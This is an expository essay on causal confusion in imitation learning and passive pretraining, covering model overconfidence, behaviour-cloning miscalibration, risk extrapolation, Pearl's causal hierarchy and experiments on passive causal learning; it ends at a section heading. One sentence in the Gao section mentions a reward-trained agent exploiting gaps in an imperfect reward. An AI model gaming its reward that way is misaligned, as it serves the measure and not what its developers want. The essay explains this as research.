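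The experiment closest to Ortega and colleagues' distinction compares how a model treats the same words when they are its own and when they are someone else's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer. They placed the answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so most of the proposed answers were wrong. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how they were asked about their confidence.

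This is the opposite of what one would want, because a user may know something the model doesn't, while the model gains no new information from giving an answer. But the result does not show that the bias comes from copying human text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it in models after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this training may have taught the models to stand by their answers.

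*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a rival account of hallucination in general. It derives errors from the ordinary statistics of learning, and its analysis does not depend on next-word prediction. Both accounts could be correct, since this one mainly explains why a false statement appears at all, while self-delusion explains why later text builds on it. Measurements so far show fairly clearly that models' own errors lead to further errors, but they do not yet show how much of this happens because a model mistakes itself for an informed author.

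### Guessing with an expert's confidence

Self-delusion starts once a model has made a guess. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Leo Gao, is about the guess itself. Suppose a support engineer can see on a screen which version of a program each customer has, and 70% have the new version. The engineer never needs to ask, so the question never appears in the transcripts. A model trained to imitate the transcripts won't ask either, even though it can't see the screen. It will give instructions for the new version 70% of the time and for the old version 30% of the time, always as confidently as the engineer.

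Gao explains this with a basic identity of probability, in which x is the model's output and h is what the expert saw:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling x from the left-hand side is equivalent to sampling h from the model's distribution over it and then acting as if the model had observed that value. Gao considers this dangerous mainly because it happens without any sign. Developers can try to give the model everything the expert knew, but if they forget something, the model will guess it.

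A model can also know more than its demonstrators, in which case it will ask questions it doesn't need to ask and then make decisions no better than theirs. The problem can arise even when the expert and the model see the same facts. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model trained to imitate that person will use it just as rarely, even if the model is bad at arithmetic. This extends Gao's argument beyond confounding to any difference in ability between the expert and the model.

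Gao's remedy begins with reinforcement learning. An agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident earns less reward, so training for reward should make it better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. But if the reward captures only part of what people want, the agent can learn to exploit the gaps. Developers commonly limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original cloned model. Gao points out that the usual penalty treats corrections to confidence like any other change, and proposes one that would penalize these corrections lightly and all other changes heavily. Gao doesn't say how to distinguish the two, and presents the idea as a research direction, with no experiment.

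Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found that models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that instruction tuning increased the average calibration error by 13 percentage points. This complicates the proposal but does not refute Gao, who addresses a different problem. In the support example, the cloned model's probabilities of 70% and 30% are perfectly calibrated as predictions of what the engineer would say, but the model still gives one of the two answers without any sign of doubt. The measurements do weaken the hope that feedback-based training will improve calibration by itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which the models that supply the reward favoured confident answers whether or not they were right.

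### What offline and interactive learners can recover

A learner that starts without the expert's knowledge may be able to acquire it during the task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode. It compares offline learners with interactive ones, which also act in the task during training.

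Their first test uses another five-armed machine. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the arm was the right one, but some signals are false. The interactive learner matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert under some conditions but failed under almost identical ones. Where it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had first picked at random, so it was right one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls.

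A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose the expert picks the right arm 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Each time the offline learner pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 80/5 = 16. If 2% of signals are false, a signal that the arm is wrong divides the odds by 98/2 = 49, so the learner soon switches to another arm. If 10% are false, the signal divides the odds by only 9, and the learner becomes more certain with almost every failure. If the expert were right only half the time, however, each pull would multiply the odds by only 4, and the learner would recover even with 10% false signals. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the offline learner succeeded under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes.

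The two learners in this test used the same formula, except that the interactive one left out the factor P(a | θ). The test shows how much damage the factor does, but not that a network learns to ignore it through practice in the task. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. One robot received a signal that it was too fast or too slow, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. In both tasks, adding the last five steps to the input lowered the reward of policies trained by behaviour cloning, although those steps could help to reveal the target. Adding them caused no such drop for DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. DAgger with this history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. Each result comes from only four runs.

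Swamy and colleagues prove that an interactive learner can match the expert's average reward in the long run. The main conditions are that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. The learner doesn't need to question an expert, because it can act in the task and compare its own behaviour with the recordings, as GAIL does. For an offline learner, the guarantee depends on the sum of all its errors in an episode, including early ones. In some tasks, its error on the recordings can fall to zero over an episode while its reward never catches up with the expert's.

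Swamy and colleagues describe interaction as both necessary and sufficient to prevent the repeated actions. It can be necessary only in the worst cases, since their offline learner succeeded in part of the range they tested. It is not always sufficient either. If the hidden fact changes from moment to moment and leaves only a brief trace, as with a horn that sounds once, no amount of history will reveal it.

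### Why a log is not enough

Ortega and colleagues propose training a model to treat its own actions as interventions. At the start of each episode, the expert is told the hidden fact Θ, but the model is not. The model predicts what the expert will do, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert then says what they would have done instead, and the model's loss is −log P(ā), where ā is the expert's action. They call this a counterfactual teaching signal because the expert's action is never carried out. The model also receives a factual signal, which scores how well it predicted the task's response.

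This works because the history in each episode contains the model's own actions, which carry no information about Θ, so a model that treated them as clues would have a higher loss. After enough training, a sufficiently flexible model will predict the expert's next action from P(A | do(past actions), past observations), which avoids the delusion. The procedure closely resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues give a different reason for it. DAgger's advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias from a hidden fact remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

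The remedy does not solve Gao's problem. An expert who knows where the prize is would never pay to look inside a box first, so a model trained this way won't either. It will guess, watch what happens and revise its guess, which works well when wrong guesses do little harm. Conversation is also difficult because the model needs to treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as observations. Either side can use any word, so the model would have to learn every word in both roles.

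A log of past behaviour cannot supply the counterfactual signal. Suppose a recorded game begins with the expert opening box 1, and the model picks box 2 when it practises on this game. The log doesn't record what the model would have found there or what the expert would have done next. The developers could switch to another recorded game that begins with box 2, but in that game the prize was in box 2. If they always switched this way, the model would find the prize every time it practised, and training would reinforce the delusion. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a log containing every possible sequence has this defect, because the expert's knowledge influenced which sequence occurred in which situation.

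The log of the box game would look exactly the same if a host waited until the player had chosen and then put the prize in the chosen box. In that game, a model that opened a box at random would win every time, so its certainty of winning, which is mistaken in the original game, would be correct. No number of recordings can show which game the expert was playing, but a single attempt by someone who didn't know where the prize was could settle it, if that person found a frog.

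The alternative is to make assumptions about what the expert knew. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) provides an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different things and, if it is, finds a suitable policy. But the algorithm requires a causal graph of the task, which has to come from outside the log. Ortega and colleagues called learning such a policy from recordings alone an open problem, and expected any solution to need hypotheses about the hidden variables.

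## The case that passive training has a lasting limit

A log of the box game misleads a learner partly because every recording in it comes from the same kind of player. A foundation model's training text, by contrast, comes from many places, periods and kinds of writer, and a correlation that is strong in one source may be weak or reversed in another. Research on risk extrapolation (REx), a training method that uses the differences between sources, gives a reason to doubt that training on enough sources will make a model drop the correlations that don't hold up.

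### Equalising the losses

A model that recognises cows partly by the grass around them will do well on photographs of farms and badly on photographs of beaches, so its average loss, or risk, will differ between the two sets. If the model relied on the animal instead, the two risks would be closer. REx therefore treats unequal risks as a sign that a model depends on something unstable, and trains the model to make them more equal.

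The version that worked best in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* is V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks. If there are m training domains and R_e is the model's risk in domain e, training minimises

R_V-REx = R_1 + … + R_m + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

When β is 0, only the sum of the risks remains and the method reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM). A very large β forces the risks to be almost equal, even if that raises all of them. The calculation needs domain labels so that each example counts towards its own domain's risk.

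The usual demonstration is Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

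Suppose the risks are error rates. A model that uses colour has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two domains, which add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. A model that uses shape has a risk of 0.25 in both, so its risks add up to 0.5 and have no variance. ERM selects the colour model because its total risk is lower. V-REx selects the shape model once β × 0.0025 exceeds the 0.2 difference in total risk, which requires β above 80. Real networks use a smoother loss and can combine colour and shape, but the same trade-off applies.

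In the experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%. A network given the digits in grey, which therefore could not use colour, reached 73.0% on the test domain, so V-REx had learned to ignore colour almost completely. But according to the caption, some of these results came from tuning on the test set. Tuning on the test domain can reveal that colour is unreliable there, and in practice nobody has that information in advance.

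DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, allows a stricter comparison, in which the experimenters choose each method's settings using only data from the training domains. In that comparison, V-REx had no clear advantage over ERM. It scored 52.1% to ERM's 52.0% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. On three other image collections, it scored 77.9% to ERM's 77.4%, 85.8% to 85.7%, and 66.7% to 67.5%. The tie on Colored MNIST is probably due to how the settings were chosen. A model that uses colour does better on held-out examples from the training domains, just as it does on the training examples, so the experimenters have no reason to choose a large β.

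One reinforcement-learning experiment used simulated robots whose observations included misleading clues. With settings tuned on one task, V-REx beat ERM on two others. V-REx can therefore help without access to the test domain, but it isn't a dependable replacement for ERM.

### When equal risks reveal causes

REx matters to the argument about passive training more for its theory than for its scores. The paper proves that a model with exactly equal risks across domains has learned how the outcome Y depends on its causes, provided that three conditions hold. The inputs X must include every direct cause of Y. The domains must differ through interventions on X, while the way Y responds to its causes stays the same. And Y must be equally hard to predict from its causes whatever values the inputs take. Without this last condition, even the correct model would have a higher risk in some domains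 than in others, and the penalty would push training away from it. The same problem arises if Y is noisier in some domains than in others, and REx did badly in small artificial tests of that kind.

For linear models, the proof requires three domains per input, each setting that input to a different value. With squared error, a wrong model's risk is a quadratic function of the input's value. Such a function can take the same value at two points but not at three, so only the right model has equal risks in all of the domains. A model with 1,000 inputs would need 3,000 domains. A second theorem covers models of any form, but it assumes equal risks under every possible intervention on X. There are infinitely many such interventions, so the theorem explains why REx is connected to causes but does not provide a practical method.

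According to the paper, ERM does not in general recover the causes of Y even when all these domains are in the data, because its solution depends on how much of the data comes from each one. In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the developers add the reversed domain to the training data as a share s of the total, and the two original domains supply the rest equally. Colour is then right 0.85 − 0.75s of the time. If ERM could use only one clue, it would keep using colour until s reached 13%. A network that can combine clues would keep giving colour some weight until s reached 47%, where colour is right half the time and carries no information about the label. Above that share, the network would use colour in the opposite direction.

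Counterexamples must therefore make up a large enough share of the training data, and the right share depends on facts about the domains that ERM does not use. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the solution.

The diary of shorts and ice cream is a harder case because it leaves out the weather, which breaks the condition that every cause is among the inputs. V-REx worked despite hidden confounders in some of the artificial tests, but the theorems don't cover them. On the diary, it could produce a model that has learned nothing about ice cream. A model that predicts ice cream with a probability of 50% every day has the same logarithmic loss in every climate, so its risks are equal.

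### Two climates in one record

The remark about ERM has grown into an argument against the scaling hypothesis, the view that passively training ever larger models on ever more data can produce generally capable AI, or at least a strong foundation for it. The argument starts from the premises that the input leaves out some causes of what the model has to predict, that training minimises the average loss over pooled data, and that the examples carry no domain labels.

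All three premises are plausible for pretraining on text. No model can predict text perfectly, which suggests that writers respond to information the model doesn't have, although chance alone would also make text unpredictable. Developers pool text from very different sources. The premise about labels is more open to question, since a passage often contains hints about its source that a model may be able to use.

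Suppose there are two diaries of 1,000 days each, one from a place where 90% of days are sunny and one from a place where 10% are. People in both places have the same habits as before. They wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days.

In the sunny place, the person wears shorts on 730 days, of which 720 are sunny. They buy ice cream on 648 of the sunny days and on two or three of the other ten, so the correct probability of an ice cream purchase, given shorts, is 0.89. In the dull place, the person wears shorts on 170 days, of which only 80 are sunny. They buy ice cream on about 94 of those 170 days, so the correct probability there is 0.56.

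Pooling the two diaries gives 900 days with shorts and 745 with both shorts and ice cream. These totals match the original diary, where half of all days were sunny, so ERM again predicts 0.83. This is the best single prediction for the pooled data, but it is 6 points too low for the sunny place and 27 points too high for the dull one. It would be right only in a place as sunny as the training data is on average.

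As with the coloured digits, the prediction depends on the mix of data. If nine tenths of the days came from the sunny place, the pooled prediction would be 0.88, and if nine tenths came from the dull place, it would be 0.66. Even when the data include the place where the model will be used, data from elsewhere still pull the prediction away from the right value. More data help only if they match the climate where the model will be used, or if a label lets the model make a different prediction for each place.

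The prediction from shorts has to weight the two ice cream rates by P(Z | X), the chance of sun on a day when the person wears shorts. It is easy to weight them by P(Z), the chance of sun on any day, which gives 0.835 for the sunny place and 0.315 for the dull one. That is the adjustment formula, and it gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the rate if somebody else made the person wear shorts. Both quantities depend on the climate, so the argument holds with either, but a forecaster and a seller need different ones.

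### From a wrong forecast to a wrong action

The argument's remaining premise is that developers train the model passively and then let it make decisions, which change the conditions under which it works. When the ice cream seller starts handing out shorts, for example, clothes no longer depend on the weather. The training data could not have included this domain, however many climates it covered, because the domain did not exist until the seller acted.

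Retraining on newer records may help less than expected. Suppose the seller hands out shorts for 2,000 days, half of them sunny, and adds these days to the original diary. The person buys ice cream on 1,150 of the new days. In the combined record, the person buys ice cream on 1,895 of the 2,900 days with shorts, or 65%, compared with 37% of the days without shorts. A model trained with ERM on this record would still associate shorts with ice cream. A model trained on the new days alone would correctly predict a 57.5% chance of ice cream, but its data would include no days without shorts for comparison.

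Proponents of the argument accept that constant retraining may keep a model's forecasts accurate, because each round picks up whatever correlations now hold. They doubt that retraining is enough once a passively trained model starts to act. In the seller's case, if the record labelled the campaign days, a reader could see that the person bought ice cream on 57.5% of all days both before and during the campaign. Assuming the weather was equally good in both periods, the campaign had no effect.

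A model may lack information about which place it is in and about what handing out shorts would do. The argument combines these two gaps, but the example of the two climates lets us separate them.

| Data | Ice cream on days with shorts | Ice cream on days without shorts | Ice cream if someone else decides about the shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny place | 89% | 68% | 83.5% |
| Dull place | 56% | 27% | 31.5% |
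| Both places pooled | 83% | 37% | 57.5% |

A label for the place corrects the forecasts. It also reduces the misleading difference between days with and without shorts from 46 points to 21 in the sunny place and 29 in the dull one, because the place accounts for some of the weather. But the true effect of shorts is zero in both places, so a model given the correct label would still give the seller bad advice. Only a label as detailed as the weather would remove the difference completely.

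A seller can also make the right decision without an accurate forecast. One who knows that shorts have no effect can decide not to buy any, without knowing whether to expect sales on 83.5% of days or 31.5%. The calculation with pooled climates therefore shows that a model's forecasts can be wrong, but not that it will misjudge its actions.

### What observation leaves open

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A shop's sales data can show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not, by themselves, what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers would react to the new price. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

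*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result about these levels. The paper describes a system with a structural causal model, which consists of the observed variables, a function that determines each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a fixed value.

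According to the theorem, complete knowledge of one level almost never settles every question at the next. "Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because every causal model has a counterpart that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

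The theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It allows hidden confounders. It assumes nothing about how a learner works, so it applies to a network of any size, with any loss function and unlimited observations.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins for each patient. In one hospital, the first coin decides whether the patient receives a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In another hospital, patients receive the treatment only if the two coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but those patients never receive it, because their coins don't match.

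In both hospitals' records, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so the treatment appears to make no difference. But if the hospitals treated everyone, the recovery rate would stay at 50% in the first and rise to 75% in the second. The second hospital is the reverse of the diary example, because its treatment has an effect but isn't correlated with recovery in the records.

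Observation can even suggest the opposite of the truth. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would if they gave it to no one. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. The doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have. If a model learned from these records and recommended the drug to everyone, more patients would die, even though the doctors it learned from were choosing well.

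The amount of missing information depends on the system, and Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, constructs systems where it is very large. One works like a set of lamps with a master switch that is on half the time. Ten lamps in the front row are on exactly when the switch is on. Each of ten lamps in the back row is on when the switch and all the front lamps wired to it are on. If nobody interferes, the lamps are either all on or all off, whatever the wiring.

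The 100 possible wires between the rows allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, and watching the lamps rules out none of them. If the wiring is random, an observer has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of correctly predicting the results of every intervention, however long they watch. Someone who can intervene can work out the wiring in ten experiments, by forcing each front lamp off in turn and seeing which back lamps stay dark when the master switch is on.

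Emadi chose this system because it is a worst case. Only two patterns of light ever occur, whereas real records contain exceptions and partial correlations that carry some causal information. Extra assumptions can also close most of the gap. The amount of missing information doesn't grow with the size of the system if the learner knows the causal graph, the background factors are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. But Emadi also constructs systems with hidden confounders where it does grow, even when the learner knows the graph. Emadi offers these results as one reason why a model trained to predict may not learn to intervene well. The results don't measure how much causal information is missing from any actual corpus.

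Bareinboim and colleagues likewise warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference is about finding assumptions that let researchers draw conclusions about interventions from observational data, and the theorem shows why such assumptions are necessary. A passive learner could have suitable assumptions built in, or could happen to favour simple causal explanations that are also true. Its conclusions would then be correct, although the observations alone would not have established them.

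The theorem supports the argument about actions in a way the two climates could not. It is also stronger than the remark about ERM in that replacing ERM with a better training method does not avoid the problem. REx is not a counterexample, because its proofs assume that the domains come from interventions on the inputs. A learner that uses those domains therefore has more than observational data.

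The argument has a gap, because the theorem concerns observational data, but a fixed record can also contain experiments. The diary would contain one if the seller had decided about the shorts by tossing a coin. The theorem therefore shows a lasting limit for passive training only on questions that the experiments in the record, together with any sound assumptions, leave open. How many such questions remain for a large text corpus depends on what a model can learn from written accounts of experiments.

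### Scaling a different kind of data

In a short forum post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, Leon Lang applies the distinction between seeing and doing to language models. He was responding to reports that larger base models, which have only been pretrained, were no longer adding as much capability as people had hoped. His explanation is that AI companies were probably scaling the wrong thing. The models learn to predict a static data set, P(X | Y), but to interact with users and the world later, they need P(X | do(A)), the distribution of what follows when they take action A.

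Lang would therefore expect scale to drive further progress if companies worked out how to train models to predict what they observe during continuing interactions. In that case, a lasting limit on passive training would not limit AI in general. Lang says he had never discussed this idea in detail and that a brief conversation might change it.

One commenter on the post points out that the paper that prompted it, on scaling laws for models of the world, used a fixed offline data set. The same commenter argues that learning to act requires reinforcement learning, which uses data far less efficiently, and that text is valuable because it contains abstractions that people developed over centuries. So even if interaction supplies the right kind of data, it may do so slowly.

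In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the prominent reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broader case for learning from interaction. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in those data. They also argue that data generated by a fixed procedure would not be enough, because a model that kept improving would soon outgrow them.

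Silver and Sutton are mostly concerned with knowledge that no record contains yet. Confounding is a different problem, since the diary gives a misleading answer about something that had already happened many times. Their argument is more similar to the one about confounding when they discuss inherited errors. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God. People moved beyond these explanations by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect an agent without a similar connection to the world to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

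Their main example of what interaction can add is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another hundred million by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that interaction can take a model beyond its human examples, but weak evidence about causal confusion, because a proof checker reliably determines whether a proof is valid and no hidden confounder affects the result. An agent that gives medical advice, by contrast, has to learn from patients whose health depends on many factors it cannot see.

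Silver and Sutton also argue that some kinds of online training are not enough. When people rate a model's answers, they usually do so before anyone has seen the consequences. The model can then learn which advice an expert approves of, but not whether the advice works, and it cannot discover a better strategy that the expert does not appreciate. They propose rewards based on measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks. They also propose that the agent learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and keep correcting it as results come in.

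A health assistant of this kind might predict how a user's sleep will change if it recommends a gym, make the recommendation and then compare the prediction with what happens. The comparison would be misleading if the assistant recommended the gym mainly to users who already seemed energetic, just as handing out shorts only in fine weather would mislead the seller. Choosing at random whether to recommend the gym to some users would avoid this problem, but the assistant would sometimes give advice that it predicts will be worse.

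## The case that fixed data can teach enough

The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning about causes passively from a record that contains experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. People who expect passive training to teach models a lot base their case on such results and on the explanations that come with them.

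### Experiments in the training text

Suppose someone posts on a forum about a car that won't start. They charge the battery, which makes no difference, and then replace the starter motor. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to estimate whether the new motor will fix the car, so it benefits from learning how batteries, motors and engines affect each other. Training rewards only prediction, but predicting this text well requires some knowledge of what happens when people change things.

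A large text corpus contains many reports of this kind, along with clinical trials, failed attempts and textbooks that explain confounding. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on training models to choose experiments, argues that scientists often describe what happens when they hold a variable fixed or disconnect part of a system, and that each such description makes a model trained on it more likely to propose a similar intervention for a similar problem. Text can also teach general rules. In work cited in Xun's *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), Vashishtha and colleagues trained transformers on demonstrations of rules for reasoning about causal graphs. The transformers could then apply the rules to more complex graphs.

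Some recorded actions are poor experiments. The doctor who chose treatments based on the severity of each patient's illness was also intervening, but the records were misleading. Written reasons can reduce this problem. If the doctor noted that a patient was already recovering, a reader can take that into account. Text is more likely to include such reasons than a driving log or a list of purchases.

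People also write down false beliefs about causes. The benchmark TruthfulQA showed that language models repeat common falsehoods, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this as consistent with a training objective that "carries no prior toward truth". Predicting a popular myth about a cure reduces a model's training loss as much as predicting the result of a careful trial. The model may learn which kinds of writer make which claims, but the prompt or further training has to determine which kind it imitates when it gives advice.

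### Books and childhood experiments

Most people who know that tiny organisms cause mould have never run a controlled experiment to check. Optimists about passive training infer that a model could also learn about causes by reading, and might even make reasonable guesses about what will happen when a model like itself starts to act.

A common reply is that people experiment long before they can read. Babies drop things and test their parents' limits. These experiments aren't randomized, but trying something different in an otherwise similar situation removes many confounders. On this view, childhood gives people an intuitive sense of cause and effect, and books only add to it. A language model trained on fixed text hasn't learned from such experiments, and the text leaves out much of what a child could see, so more of the possible confounders are missing from its data.

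This reply works better for basic physics, such as falling cups, than for diet and disease. Childhood play teaches a lot about basic physics, but much less about how three or more uncertain quantities affect each other. Adults still regularly mistake correlation for causation unless someone has taught them the difference, and researchers took centuries to work out the modern theory. In these cases, reading provides something that experience did not. It is less clear whether a huge body of text and a little practice can replace childhood experiments. Optimists think they probably can, mainly because pretraining has worked so well so far.

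Sceptics also distinguish between talking correctly about causes and reasoning with them. A model asked about the ice cream seller may answer that sunshine accounts for both the shorts and the sales, because many people have written similar explanations. But if it manages the seller's budget and has only a spreadsheet of clothes and sales, it may buy shorts in order to raise sales. The sceptics accept that a model needs some causal reasoning to imitate human discussions of causes, and they think it plausible that models will learn this, though perhaps not robustly at a realistic scale. They doubt more strongly that a model will use the causal statements it has read in the calculations behind its other predictions and choices.

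Optimists argue that people do sophisticated causal analysis explicitly, in words or on paper, rather than by intuition. A model that writes out its reasoning before it acts might not need correct causal intuitions either. This argument is convincing when the model does reason explicitly and then acts on the result, but less so for the quick judgements that come first, such as noticing that a spreadsheet leaves out a possible cause like the weather. Even some optimists are less sure how well a model will learn to judge which causes are plausible.

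### Copying someone who experiments

A model might know many causal facts and still be unable to discover a new one. Lampinen and colleagues quote critics who say that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". They reply that a passive learner can copy a method for finding causes, as well as the causes other people have found.

Suppose a system has variables X₀ to Xₙ, and the training data show an expert working with many different systems of this kind. In each recording, the expert's actions have the form

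do(X₀ = x₀), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x′), …

The expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what happens to the others, then uses the results to choose actions that achieve a goal. The experiments follow the same sequence each time, so a cloned policy can easily learn them. If the policy repeats them on a new system, it gets the information it needs to work out how that system behaves. It can then, in principle, choose the right actions.

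This avoids the problem in the box game, where the expert knew the position of the prize before the recording began. Here the expert starts out ignorant and learns from results that are also in the recording. When the policy takes over, its own experiments give it the same kind of results, so it doesn't have to treat its choices as evidence about anything hidden. The argument depends on the policy continuing to experiment properly on unfamiliar systems and interpreting results unlike any in its training data.

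Lampinen and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial systems with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph with new effect strengths. An agent had five steps to explore, and at each step it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It was then told which variable to maximise. The agent trained purely by behaviour cloning, on recordings of an expert who tried every variable once and then chose the best action.

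In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a shared cause could make them correlate. In the tests, the best way to raise E was to change either D or a variable that influenced E through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design indicated that what it learned about A and B might also apply to D and E.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward in both tests. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value, or changing the variable with the strongest statistical relation to the target. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. It had therefore found and used a causal link that was absent from its training data, which a model that could only reproduce known links could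 not do.

This success depended on acting at test time. Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that had no exploration phase, or that could only watch the system during it. Both kinds did much worse, even on the types of graph they had trained on, though the agents that watched did better than those with no exploration phase. Success also depended on varied training data. The main experiment used 1,277 different graph structures. With 428 structures the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit.

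A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one episode, and the agent received a signal showing which five. It learned to test each of those once and ignore the others, even for combinations it had never seen in training. Experimenters rarely receive such a signal, and deciding what might matter is often the hard part, as with the diary keeper who never thought to record the weather.

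Behaviour cloning does not always work this well. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which it performed poorly on another causal learning task. A decision transformer in the same work did somewhat better, but only when the experimenters forced it to explore.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a simulated room containing objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, without being told which one. It has a magic wand that can change an object's features. For example, it can make one object a different shape, pick it up and see whether a reward follows. After three such experiments, it loses the wand and has to choose between objects that are each unique in a different feature.

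Passively trained agents learned this task from images. They did equally well with new combinations of features and coped with a harder arrangement of objects than any in training. During training they had to predict both actions and short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the hidden feature. Agents trained without the explanations learned and generalised less well.

Explanations had a larger effect when the other data was ambiguous. In a separate experiment, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards fit a rule based on any of the three. The agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature. In a test where a different object was unique in each feature, agents trained on explanations about shape nearly always chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations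 about texture chose by texture.

The explanations helped as the spoken instructions in CIVIL did, which told a robot to reach for the cup and not the place beside the bowl. But they also determined what the agent learned, since changing the explanations changed its behaviour even when the actions and rewards stayed the same. A wrong explanation would presumably have taught the wrong feature just as effectively. Pearl argues that a system which only optimises some property of its data, with no "reference to the world outside the data", cannot get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide this reference. That is plausible only if whoever wrote the explanation had learned the truth some other way.

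Finally, Lampinen and colleagues turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four example games in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two. The model then played a game in which the third feature mattered. It could generalise to this feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably when they included both. With both in the prompt, its accuracy stayed far above the 25% chance rate when the final choice included an unexpected fourth object.

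The prompt made the experiments fairly easy to copy. In all four examples, the expert tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could follow the same order and only the conclusion was new. Lampinen and colleagues also tried examples in which the expert stopped testing other features after finding the right one, and performance fell. The drop was drastic when texture was the new feature, because none of the examples then showed the expert testing it. They had also chosen the best of ten prompts for each condition, using games about the two familiar features. Chinchilla could therefore apply a method from a well-chosen prompt, but the test does not show that it would have thought of the method without one.

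Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning can be much more effective or efficient than passive learning in people, animals and artificial agents. They do not dismiss confounding as a problem for passive learners, and they note that medical experts still argue about it. They expect models that also train actively to generally develop more robust causal strategies. Their systems were small, had no feedback loops, and allowed only a limited range of experiments. The results refute the claim that passive training can never produce an agent that discovers causes, but they do not show how often it will do so outside such systems.

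### When experiments and correlations disagree

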